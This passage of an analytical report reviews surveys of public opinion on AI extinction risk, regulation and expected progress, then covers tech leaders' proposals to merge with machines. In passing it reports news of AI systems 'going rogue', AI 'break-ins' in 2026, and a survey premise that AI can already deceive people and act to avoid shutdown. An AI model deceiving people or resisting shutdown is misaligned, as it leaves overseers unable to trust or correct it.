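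The Observatory also thinks that awareness is growing faster than before, though it calls this claim more speculative. The share rose by 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month after that. The difference is 0.8 points a month, but its margin of error is about 1.1, so although awareness has almost certainly risen, its growth may not have sped up. The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and a summer of news about AI systems going rogue caused the latest rise. That is plausible, but five surveys aren't enough to test it.

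These margins assume random sampling, but the participants chose to answer online surveys for money. They may well see more news about AI than other Americans do, which would inflate all five figures. That would not explain the rise unless the kind of person who uses Prolific has changed since 2022. The author also acknowledges that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself.

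### What the Observatory's question measures

The question is only a rough test of awareness. Respondents who write "robots" count as aware even if they know the idea only from the *Terminator* films and have never heard of Geoffrey Hinton. The test also misses people who have read Hinton's warnings closely but think nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are all more likely to wipe out humanity.

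When the Existential Risk Observatory published its December 2025 result, a reader raised the second of these objections. The author agreed but doubted that it mattered much, since most people find extinction almost absurd and very few have three other causes seriously in mind. This reply is unconvincing because respondents have to name three causes, and it isn't hard to think of three without AI, even for someone who considers them all far-fetched.

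The result seems better treated as the share of people who rank AI among the most likely causes of extinction, and 34% is high for that. Another reader thought that even the earlier 24% meant awareness-raising was nearly done, because many more people must have heard the claim than place it in their top three. That is a fair inference, but we can't tell from the survey how many more. We also can't tell where the people who named AI got the idea, which could have been from a scientist, a film or a relative.

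### Reactions to the 2023 extinction statement

The clearest evidence of how people respond to a specific expert warning is a three-year-old survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. On 2 and 3 June 2023, a few days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, Rethink Priorities showed the sentence to 2,407 American adults. These respondents also came from Prolific, but the researchers adjusted the results to match the adult population by age, sex, race, education, income, party and state.

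About 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Two months earlier, on the same website, only 12% of the Observatory's participants had named AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of extinction. Even if everyone who named AI would have agreed with the statement, most of the agreement that Rethink Priorities recorded must have come from people who would not have raised the subject themselves.

Despite this agreement, about 68% said that they worried about AI's harms "only a little bit" or less in their daily lives, compared with 71% in a similar poll that April. If one picked a random American from each poll, the one from June would be more worried 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. So the statement had hardly changed how worried people were, at least within its first few days.

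Rethink Priorities also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Half the public would give 15% or more, and the mean was 26%. The most common answer was around 1%, and 13% put the chance at exactly zero. In April, when the answer options were words instead of percentages, about 66% had chosen "not at all likely".

Opinion can hardly have changed that much in two months when worry barely moved. The format of the question probably accounts for most of the difference, as it did for the college graduates whose estimates differed almost a million-fold. The Observatory had the same trouble when it asked for probabilities. Many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they saw no danger from AI. The public's median of 15% therefore doesn't mean that the public is three times as alarmed as the AI researchers, whose median was 5%. The researchers' question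 also covered outcomes that people would survive.

The same organisation then asked a new sample to explain their answers in their own words. In this sample, 31% disagreed with the statement, and the researchers sorted their comments by theme. Some comments fit more than one theme, and others fit none.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
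| Other problems matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | 7% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% | 3% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% | 2% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% | 1% |

Only about 7% of the whole sample flatly denied that AI would cause extinction. The most common objection was that other problems mattered more, which the statement may have prompted by putting AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people replied that those two were worse, or brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half raised this objection, compared with 28% of the older half. Some of them may have thought the danger from AI was real but less pressing.

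Those who said "not yet" seem to have misunderstood the statement. The scientists who signed it were mostly worried about machines that did not exist in 2023, so pointing out that the chatbots of 2023 were harmless does not address their concern. A few people reasoned, mistakenly, that AI can only do what someone has programmed it to do. It is unclear how many would say the same after the AI break-ins of 2026.

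The reasons people give may also be unreliable. People often don't know why they hold an opinion, and they may think up a reason only when a researcher asks for one.

### Where the public and the experts differ

The public does not simply follow the experts. The two groups answer the same questions about AI differently, and the public is often more pessimistic. Pew asked American adults and AI experts matching questions about the next twenty years, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, sets their answers side by side.

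| Expect AI to have a good effect on | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |

About 64% of the public thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over that period, and 5% thought it would lead to more. Among experts, the figures were 39% and 19%. The two groups agreed on little except that AI would harm elections and personal relationships.

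Wiblin, a podcast host, interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, about this "night and day" gap. In Pew's surveys, people were willing to let AI help with daily chores, but they feared that it would erode human abilities and that nobody could really control it. The second fear is close to what the most worried scientists say, though people could have come to it without hearing from scientists.

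The public may be less hopeful than experts because it hasn't heard their reasons, or because it has heard them and doesn't believe them, perhaps because people who build AI for a living have reason to speak well of it. Comparing the two groups' opinions can't distinguish between these explanations. Experts have also chosen to spend their careers on AI, so they would probably like it more than other people do, whatever the public had heard.

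In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared the public's hopes and fears about AI with those of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. They drew the influential group's views from the magazine's interviews and had 330 Americans, again from Prolific, write down their own before seeing any of them. Jobs were the most common theme in both groups. After that, the public wrote most about better medicine and other services, irresponsible use, time saved on dull tasks and misinformation. The influential group talked about privacy, irresponsible use, innovation and conflict between countries.

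Moreira and colleagues conclude that the public fears AI getting out of control, while influential people talk about regulation, "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money. Their data offer limited support for this. Loss of control is not among the five most common themes in what the public wrote. Some participants mentioned it, including 15 of the most fearful white participants, but many more wrote about work. A magazine interview shows what someone chose to tell a journalist, or what the journalist chose to print, but not their reasons, so the remark about motives is guesswork.

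In the later part of the study, participants compared pairs of hopes and fears taken from the famous group and picked the one they would rather society spent money on. Their priorities were closest to those of influential people under 38, followed by academics and people who were not billionaires. They had the least in common with older people on the list, and billionaires and people who work in Silicon Valley also ranked low. So the executives people hear from most often may be among those whose priorities they share least.

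### Expectations of AI's progress

In the most recent comparison, *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and staff at Anthropic, where the study was done, mostly the same questions about how capable AI will become. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, as did 5% of American workers.

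A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that in August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults who had volunteered for its online panel, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff across all departments. Half of the adults answered questions about 2030, and the other half about 2027.

Between 12% and 21% of public respondents answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded them from each result. Including them lowers the share of the public who expected a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. The 39% figure had risen to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September.

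The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, which counts against the idea that the public has simply failed to notice recent progress. They differed in how much further they expected AI to go and how much use they get out of it now. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. The researchers suggest that the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories about the economy. In support of this, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups.

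Experience can't be the only explanation, because people who expect a great deal from AI are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic. Its staff also don't represent experts in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems considerably less confident, with a median date of 2050 for a much broader milestone.

Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to see how fast the American economy would grow in 2030 if that person were right. The median was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Even the public's figure is about twice the growth rate that Americans are used to. Most people would probably be surprised to learn that their answers implied such fast growth, so someone who expects a lot from AI may not have thought through what would follow.

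### How people think AI works

Nearly everyone has heard of AI, but fewer people are familiar with particular chatbots. In a Pew survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, 95% had heard at least a little about AI. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) asked 2,076 registered voters about chatbots in February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. It found that 27% were familiar with ChatGPT, 22% were somewhat familiar, 32% had heard of it but didn't know much about it, and 19% had never heard of it. More than half (57%) had never heard of DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot that had shaken stock markets a few weeks earlier.

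Many more people use chatbots now, so these figures are surely out of date, but they show how slowly news about AI can travel beyond the people who follow it. A voter who had not heard of ChatGPT could hardly have known that its maker wanted to build superintelligence. But plenty of people use a product every day without knowing what the company behind it is trying to do. Pollsters who want to learn whether the public knows about the goal of superintelligence have to ask about it directly, preferably with an open question such as "As far as you know, what are the leading AI companies trying to build?"

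Many people also don't know how a chatbot produces its answers. The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked what ChatGPT does when it is given a question. About 45% thought it looked up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses. Both are wrong, because a chatbot composes its answer piece by piece, using patterns it learned from an enormous amount of text.

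This mistake could strongly affect how people respond to the warnings. Someone who thinks a chatbot only retrieves stored answers would see no reason to fear that it might escape or resist being switched off, and would think a scientist who warned of this was a crank. The people who told Rethink Priorities that AI only does what someone has programmed it to do seem to have had a similar idea. To test the connection, a pollster would need to ask the same respondents how a chatbot works and whether they find the warnings believable.

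Moreira and colleagues asked their 330 participants to describe AI to a friend, and sorted the descriptions into four groups. The largest group, at 40%, described a system that analyses information and makes predictions. Another 25% described something like a human companion, 23% a force that would upend jobs and society, and 12% a time-saving assistant. Field found that AI specialists are divided in a similar way.

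### What people think experts believe

The Observatory, Rethink Priorities and Anthropic all asked people for their own views on AI, but none of their published results show what people think AI researchers believe. Pew's comparison shows the opinions of two groups, but not what either group thinks of the other. Moreira and colleagues came a little closer by asking participants how widely other people, though not experts, shared their hopes and fears.

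The lack of data on how much the public thinks experts agree is the most serious gap in the evidence, because the gateway belief model starts from that perception. Without such data, researchers can't tell whether the public misjudges expert opinion, or in which direction. People may overestimate how many AI researchers expect disaster if they have mostly seen headlines about Hinton and Musk, or underestimate it if they have mostly heard executives promise cures for disease.

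To test what the public knows, a pollster would need a question with a known answer, such as "Out of every 100 AI researchers, how many do you think would put the chance of a catastrophe as bad as human extinction at 10% or more?" In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the figure was between 38 and 51, depending on the question. The pollster could then see whether people underestimate how common the concern is, as with a guess of 5, or overlook how divided researchers are, as with a guess of 95.

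The answers would also help separate people who have not heard the warnings from people who have heard them and disagree. Very different people can give the same answers to the existing questions. The table shows how six imaginary people would most likely answer the two best-known ones.

| The person | Names AI as one of three causes of extinction | Agrees with the 2023 statement on reading it |
|---|---|---|
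| Has never heard the warnings | No | Perhaps |
| Has only seen films about killer robots | Yes | Probably |
| Has heard the warnings, but thinks they are about today's chatbots | No | No |
| Has heard them, but thinks that only a few cranks agree | No | No |
| Knows that many researchers are worried, and thinks they are wrong | No | No |
| Accepts the warnings, but thinks three other dangers are more likely | No | Probably |

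Three of the six would answer "no" both times, but for different reasons. One thinks the warnings are about today's chatbots and needs a better explanation of them. Another thinks the warnings come from a few cranks and might reconsider after seeing a survey of researchers. The third knows what researchers think and disagrees. Only a better argument would help there, and hearing the same warning again might only annoy this person.

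## Surveys of what the public expects and wants

In the year before September 2026, most Americans told pollsters that they expected superhuman AI and wanted strict rules for it, but very few counted AI among the issues that mattered most to them. The most detailed survey comes from the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answers. It published the survey on 19 October 2025, three days before releasing its statement calling for a prohibition of superintelligence.

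### The Future of Life Institute survey

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, covers a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted by text message and online panel from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of each kind of AI before answering questions about it.

Respondents read that expert-level AI would pursue complex goals on its own and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. It could, for example, run a research project from start to finish or treat patients as well as a specialist doctor. Superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and could outmanoeuvre human organisations and design even better AI. Respondents also read that several large companies were trying to build such systems, that supporters expected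 great benefits, and that critics warned of serious risks.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises the results.

| Respondents who | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expect it within two years (expert-level) or five years (superhuman) | 49% | 49% |
| Expect someone to develop it | 75% | 67% |
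| Expect governments or technical limits to prevent it | 15% | 23% |
| Want nobody ever to develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Want development to wait for proof that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |

The last two rows for superhuman AI add up to 64%, the figure the institute publicised. Only 5% wanted companies to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, but around half expected them to build it quickly and with minimal safeguards.

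Respondents also expected superhuman AI much sooner than most experts do. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 for a less demanding milestone. Respondents may have given earlier dates because the description they read said that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks. But few respondents accepted that claim when Bryson Gillette asked about it, and their own dates for expert-level and superhuman AI were about three years apart.

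Americans also expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than experts did long before the recent warnings. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports on a 2018 survey in which the median American gave a 54% chance that it would exist by 2028. An expert survey from the same period had given a 50% chance by 2061.

The institute also stresses that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers wanted superhuman AI stopped, at least until there is proof of safety, compared with 49% of low scorers. This finding is partly circular, because respondents scored points for recognising that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being switched off, and anyone who believes either has a reason to want safeguards. By contrast, people who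 rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to letting technology companies decide.

Seventy-three percent of respondents supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and about as many wanted testing like that for new medicines. Sixty-four percent supported an immediate pause until there is proof of safety. Since the two figures add up to 137%, at least 37% of respondents must have supported both slow development and a pause. Among low scorers, 39% supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation was still the most popular approach.

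The answers probably reflect some acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a question proposes. They show that most people lean towards caution, but they don't reliably show which policy people would choose if they could have only one.

Oddly, 23% also called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason *not* to develop superhuman AI. Some presumably thought extinction too far-fetched to count, but others may have misread the negative in the question. Respondents also rated all six risks much the same. Extinction was considered a good reason not to build superhuman AI by 66%, and 61% said the same of the "transformation of human society and values."

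### How far other polls agree

A sponsor that wants a prohibition has a strong incentive to choose questions that will produce support for one. Respondents could easily say that developers should prove AI safe first, because no question asked them to give up something they valued, such as an earlier cure for a disease, in return for that proof. These results can be checked against the findings of pollsters without a campaign.

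*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, may be the best of these polls for this purpose. The center recruits its panel by random selection, so it doesn't rely on people who volunteer for surveys. In June and July 2026, 68% of 1,320 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much. In April, YouGov (2026) found that 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less.

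Neither question included a trade-off, but one from Gallup did. Gallup found that 80% of adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% would put speed first. Its partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, so it had no obvious reason to favour the majority's answer.

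The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented respondents with the argument that regulation could harm innovation. They were receptive to it, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five congressional proposals for regulation that the survey covered.

The Future of Life Institute's wording therefore did not create the general wish for regulation. Support for a pause or a ban, however, depends heavily on the alternative. The clearest evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute (2026), which itself advocates regulation. It gave 1,007 likely voters three choices between two ways of governing the most advanced AI.

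| Choice | Preferred option | Other option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 20% |

Most of these voters wanted mandatory standards and would accept a ban only if the alternative was nothing. A campaigner for a ban could therefore truthfully report that 63% chose one, and an opponent that 21% did. The Future of Life Institute's respondents might have divided the same way if they had been asked to choose between a pause and strict licensing.

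None of the polls by neutral bodies asked whether anyone should build superhuman AI, so no independent poll has checked the institute's 64%. It is also unclear how much people expect from the rules they ask for. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that in February 2026, 67% of adults had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively.

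### Expecting extinction without ranking AI as an issue

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) gives evidence that people can believe AI is likely to cause human extinction without treating it as a top political issue. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

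These three numbers are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) put AI in their top two political priorities, compared with about 5% of the rest (4 out of 73). The figures are rounded, so there may be no difference at all. Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made voters hardly any more likely to treat it as a priority. Most of those who did presumably had other concerns about AI, such as jobs.

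It is still too strong to say that voters "don't care". Each voter can name only two issues, and rising prices are hard to displace. The list of issues may also hide concern about AI. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans in May for their most important issue, 31% chose inflation and 15% chose jobs and the economy, but AI was not on the list. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI would probably have chosen jobs. On a longer list of 39 issues in January 2026, AI ranked 29th, though it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue (Blue Rose Research, 2026).

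Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Jain compares it to the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. This is what Zaller means by a latent opinion. The comparison is only partly reassuring for anyone who hopes that voters will react in time, because abortion rights can be restored after an election, but human extinction could not be reversed.

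### Why the share expecting extinction varies from 22% to 53%

Seven months before The Argument's poll, YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults a similar question for Yahoo, and 53% thought catastrophe likely, almost double The Argument's figure. YouGov (2026) asked about a blunter claim for *The Economist* in nearly the same week as The Argument's poll and got 22%. In 2023, YouGov had got 46% when it asked about concern.

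| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | It is very or somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future | 53% |
| YouGov, 2023 | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov for *The Economist*, May to June 2026 | They agree that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | 22% |

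The questions differ too much for these results to show a fall in fear. "Destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct", since a person might say that AI will destroy humanity by ruining art, work or friendship. "At some point in the future" sets no time limit, and many things are likely given enough time. People can also be concerned about an outcome they consider unlikely, such as a house fire.

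The answer options in the Yahoo poll probably mattered too. Respondents could choose "very likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely" or "not likely at all", and the published shares leave none for "not sure", so even people who had never thought about the question had to choose one of the four. While 34% of respondents chose "somewhat likely", 20% chose "very likely", which is much closer to the results of the two polls from 2026.

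The destruction of humanity was also one of five predictions that respondents rated together, and all five came out much the same.

| Prediction about AI | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|
| It will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| It will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it | 63% |
| It will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
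| It will help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 60% |
| It will destroy humanity | 53% |

At least 24% of respondents (61 + 63 − 100) must have thought it likely both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Those predictions are very hard to reconcile. The simplest explanation is that many people used "somewhat likely" to mean "I suppose that could happen", whether the prediction was hopeful or grim. If so, the 53% figure is closer to the share of people who won't rule out disaster than to the share who expect it.

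The *Economist* question had the opposite problem. Its claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic AI researchers. Respondents were not shown a name, and half of them disagreed with the claim. That doesn't support YouGov's conclusion that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a one in three chance of killing everyone should disagree that everyone will die if anybody builds it, but would still be far more worried than the median AI researcher.

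The Argument's 27% seems the best single estimate, as of mid-2026, of the share of people who expected extinction, mainly because its question was neither as loose as Yahoo's nor as absolute as Yudkowsky's claim. The Argument also polled only registered voters, while Yahoo sampled from all adults, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the two polls comes from the wording and how much from the sample. Only an experiment that gave different wordings to random halves of one sample could settle that.

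### Slower trends

Pollsters have to repeat the same question to tell whether opinion has changed. *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (Our World in Data, 2026) explains that this is rare for AI, and that two YouGov series are among the few that allow such comparisons. One of them, *Robot intelligence*, surveys between 1,001 and 1,085 American adults twice a year. Our World in Data republishes data from January 2021 onward.

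Respondents choose whether they agree most that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, that robots will be able to become more intelligent in the future, or that they never will. They can also answer "none of these" or "don't know". Since they can choose only one statement, they can't endorse two that conflict, as many did in the Yahoo poll. With samples of this size, a change of less than about four points between two surveys could easily be due to chance. The word "robots" is also a weakness, since it may make respondents think of a machine with arms and legs instead of a chatbot.

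How clever the public thinks AI already is depends on whom it is compared with. In the *Economist* poll of late May 2026, 43% said AI reasons worse than humans, 21% about the same and 17% better. When YouGov later asked people to compare AI with "the average person", 33% thought AI was better and 29% worse. A sizeable minority therefore think AI has already surpassed ordinary people, which is a much lower standard than surpassing the best of them.

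In polls about the pace of AI, a difference in answer options can easily be mistaken for a trend. Gottfried and colleagues found in February that 63% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast. YouGov (2026) found 71% on 9–11 May and 65% less than three weeks later.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Share saying "too fast" among those who chose one of these answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
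| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |

About three-quarters of Americans with a view on the pace of AI thought it was moving too fast, and there is no sign that this changed between February and June. In the February poll, 16% of respondents said they were not sure, but the answers in the early May poll add up to 100% without a "not sure" group. When the undecided are left out, all three polls give similar shares saying "too fast", and the poll with the highest headline figure has the lowest share.

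Pew has the longest series on general feeling about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) updated it in August with a June survey of 3,488 adults. The table shows the share who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
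| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT spread and the first famous extinction warnings appeared, so the series can't separate their effects. The overall figure has barely moved since, although between 2024 and 2026 concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and fell by nine among people aged 50 to 64.

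Over roughly the same three years, the share of the Existential Risk Observatory's participants who named AI as a likely cause of extinction rose from 12% to 34%. If both series are right, many more people came to see AI as a cause of extinction, but the public as a whole did not become more worried about it. The people who changed their minds may already have been worried about AI for other reasons. Pew's question is also about daily life, which probably makes people think of work and chatbots. The same Pew survey found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026) got a similar result, 70%, in March.

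Stable totals can also hide many changes in individual opinion. The Annenberg center interviewed the same 1,241 people in early spring and summer 2026. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. But the correlation between people's answers on the two occasions was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that the answers lined up perfectly. The panel's overall opinion did shift on a more concrete, local issue, as opposition to new local data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, rose from 49% to 61% in four months.

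### China and other countries

Almost all of this evidence is American, and Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In 2024 the polling firm Ipsos asked adults in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index reports that 83% agreed in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand. Only 39% agreed in the United States, close to the 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands.

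The 44-point gap between China and the United States is too large to be due to chance, but the survey method may explain some of it. Ipsos polls online, and its samples in countries such as China overrepresent well-educated city dwellers, who have probably gained more from technology than their compatriots. People in some countries also agree more readily with survey statements, which makes them appear more enthusiastic when enthusiasm is measured by agreement.

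The Ipsos question is about products people can already use, so it doesn't measure what the Chinese public thinks of superhuman AI. Someone who likes a translation app may still fear an AI that is smarter than every scientist, just as many Americans use chatbots and want AI to slow down. Still, the results mean we can't assume that the American figures on extinction or regulation hold elsewhere, especially in China, the country American companies most often name as their rival.

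## Statements and surveys on mind uploading and merging with machines

Most polls about superhuman AI ask whether companies should build it or hold back. A few technology leaders have openly proposed for years that people live with it by merging with machines, through brain implants or eventually by uploading their minds. This is a minority proposal and does not represent the advice of AI researchers in general.

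### Ray Kurzweil's forecasts

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works on AI at Google, gives the most detailed timetable in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*. He predicts that AI will match human intelligence by 2029 and immediately surpass it. He expects robots the size of red blood cells to enter people's brains through the capillaries in the late 2030s and wirelessly connect the brain's top layer to extra digital neurons in the cloud. He thinks this will have expanded human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, an event he calls the Singularity. He tells people who fear competing with AI that it "is not an alien invasion", because it grows out of humanity and will reflect it.

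In a review that calls Kurzweil's forecast "fanciful", Publishers Weekly mentions his suggestion in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that people may one day be able to transfer their memories and personality to a digital medium.

The last step of his timetable looks rushed by his own figures. He says that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 75 quadrillion-fold in 85 years, which is about 56 doublings, or one every 18 months. A millionfold gain takes 20 doublings, or 30 years at that average pace, but he allows less than ten. Faster progress or connecting brains to computers that are already enormous could close the gap.

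In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level by 2029. By his account, Stanford University then held a conference on the prediction, and 80% of the experts attending thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Their estimate now looks much less accurate than his. But being right about the speed of computers is weak evidence that he can predict how surgeons, regulators and patients will respond to merging brains with machines.

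In September 2026 Ray Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian company that wants to link brains to computers without surgery. Users would inhale tiny charged particles through the nose, and a cap containing magnetic coils would then control the particles to read or stimulate brain cells (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Subsense is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed at the launch was a non-working mock-up. Kurzweil told the audience that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers."

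### Sam Altman and Merge Labs

Altman published *The Merge* in 2017, two years after OpenAI began. He argues that people and machines have already begun to merge, since phones direct what we do and social media feeds determine how we feel. He expects superhuman AI to follow, because he thinks scientific advances eventually happen unless physics forbids them. In his view, people can then either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main software) and fade away, or work out how to merge successfully. He says the merge could involve electrodes in the brain, or just close friendship with a chatbot.

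In a 2016 interview quoted in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), Altman called uploading our brains to the cloud the "full-on-crazy version" of merging with machines and added, "I'd love that." He later signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to make uploading possible for its customers after they die.

He returned to the idea in a 2025 essay quoted by TechRadar, writing that "the merge happens slowly". He also co-founded Merge Labs, which develops brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals between a brain and a computer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced an investment in the company on 15 January 2026. The funding round raised about $250 million, and TechInformed gives a reported valuation of roughly $850 million.

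Merge Labs wants to combine biological and artificial intelligence to improve human abilities, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. OpenAI's announcement described the interfaces more modestly, as "a more direct way to express intent". Someone who read only the announcement might think of them as an improved input device, like a better keyboard. The company's name is a clearer clue to its goal, but only for people who know what "the merge" means in Silicon Valley.

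On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate people" and not replace them. Torres thinks this is hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier statements. It is easier than Torres suggests, because merging with machines is a kind of augmentation. But readers can therefore take "augment" to mean either a helpful assistant or a brain implant, and feel sure they have understood him either way.

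### Elon Musk and Neuralink

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build brain implants because he fears AI. In a 2018 interview, reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that digital intelligence would far exceed biological intelligence, and compared humanity's prospects with those of monkeys and apes, which humans pushed into small patches of jungle and zoos after becoming much smarter than them. Neuralink's long-term aim was therefore "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence", through a chip and tiny wires in the skull. He thought this was probably about a decade away.

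Musk also gave a political reason, which Altman's post does not include. He argued that if people can share in machine intelligence directly, governments and large corporations won't have a monopoly on it. He called this a "sort of democratization of intelligence".

In 2024 Musk still described symbiosis as the long-term goal. He said the obstacle was that people take in and give out information far more slowly than computers do, and he added that an implant could speed this up (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat*). By Oreskovic's count, roughly a dozen people had a Neuralink implant as of September 2026.

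Musk's latest use of the phrase "biological bootloader" may sound stranger to the public than any of this. He had long used it as a warning. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October he recast it, saying that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. He continued to raise concerns about AI safety. Someone who heard both versions could be unsure whether Musk thinks that giving rise to machines that outlast us would be a disaster or an achievement.

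### Peter Thiel's pause

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, has said less about merging than his critics imply. *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) reprints a well-known exchange from Ross Douthat's June 2025 interview with him for *The New York Times*. Douthat said that many people in AI seemed to want a successor species, or a merger of mind and machine, and suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said he didn't know, and said the question contained many others. When Douthat asked directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said "Yes", and added that he would also like us to "radically solve these problems". He then talked about technology defeating death.

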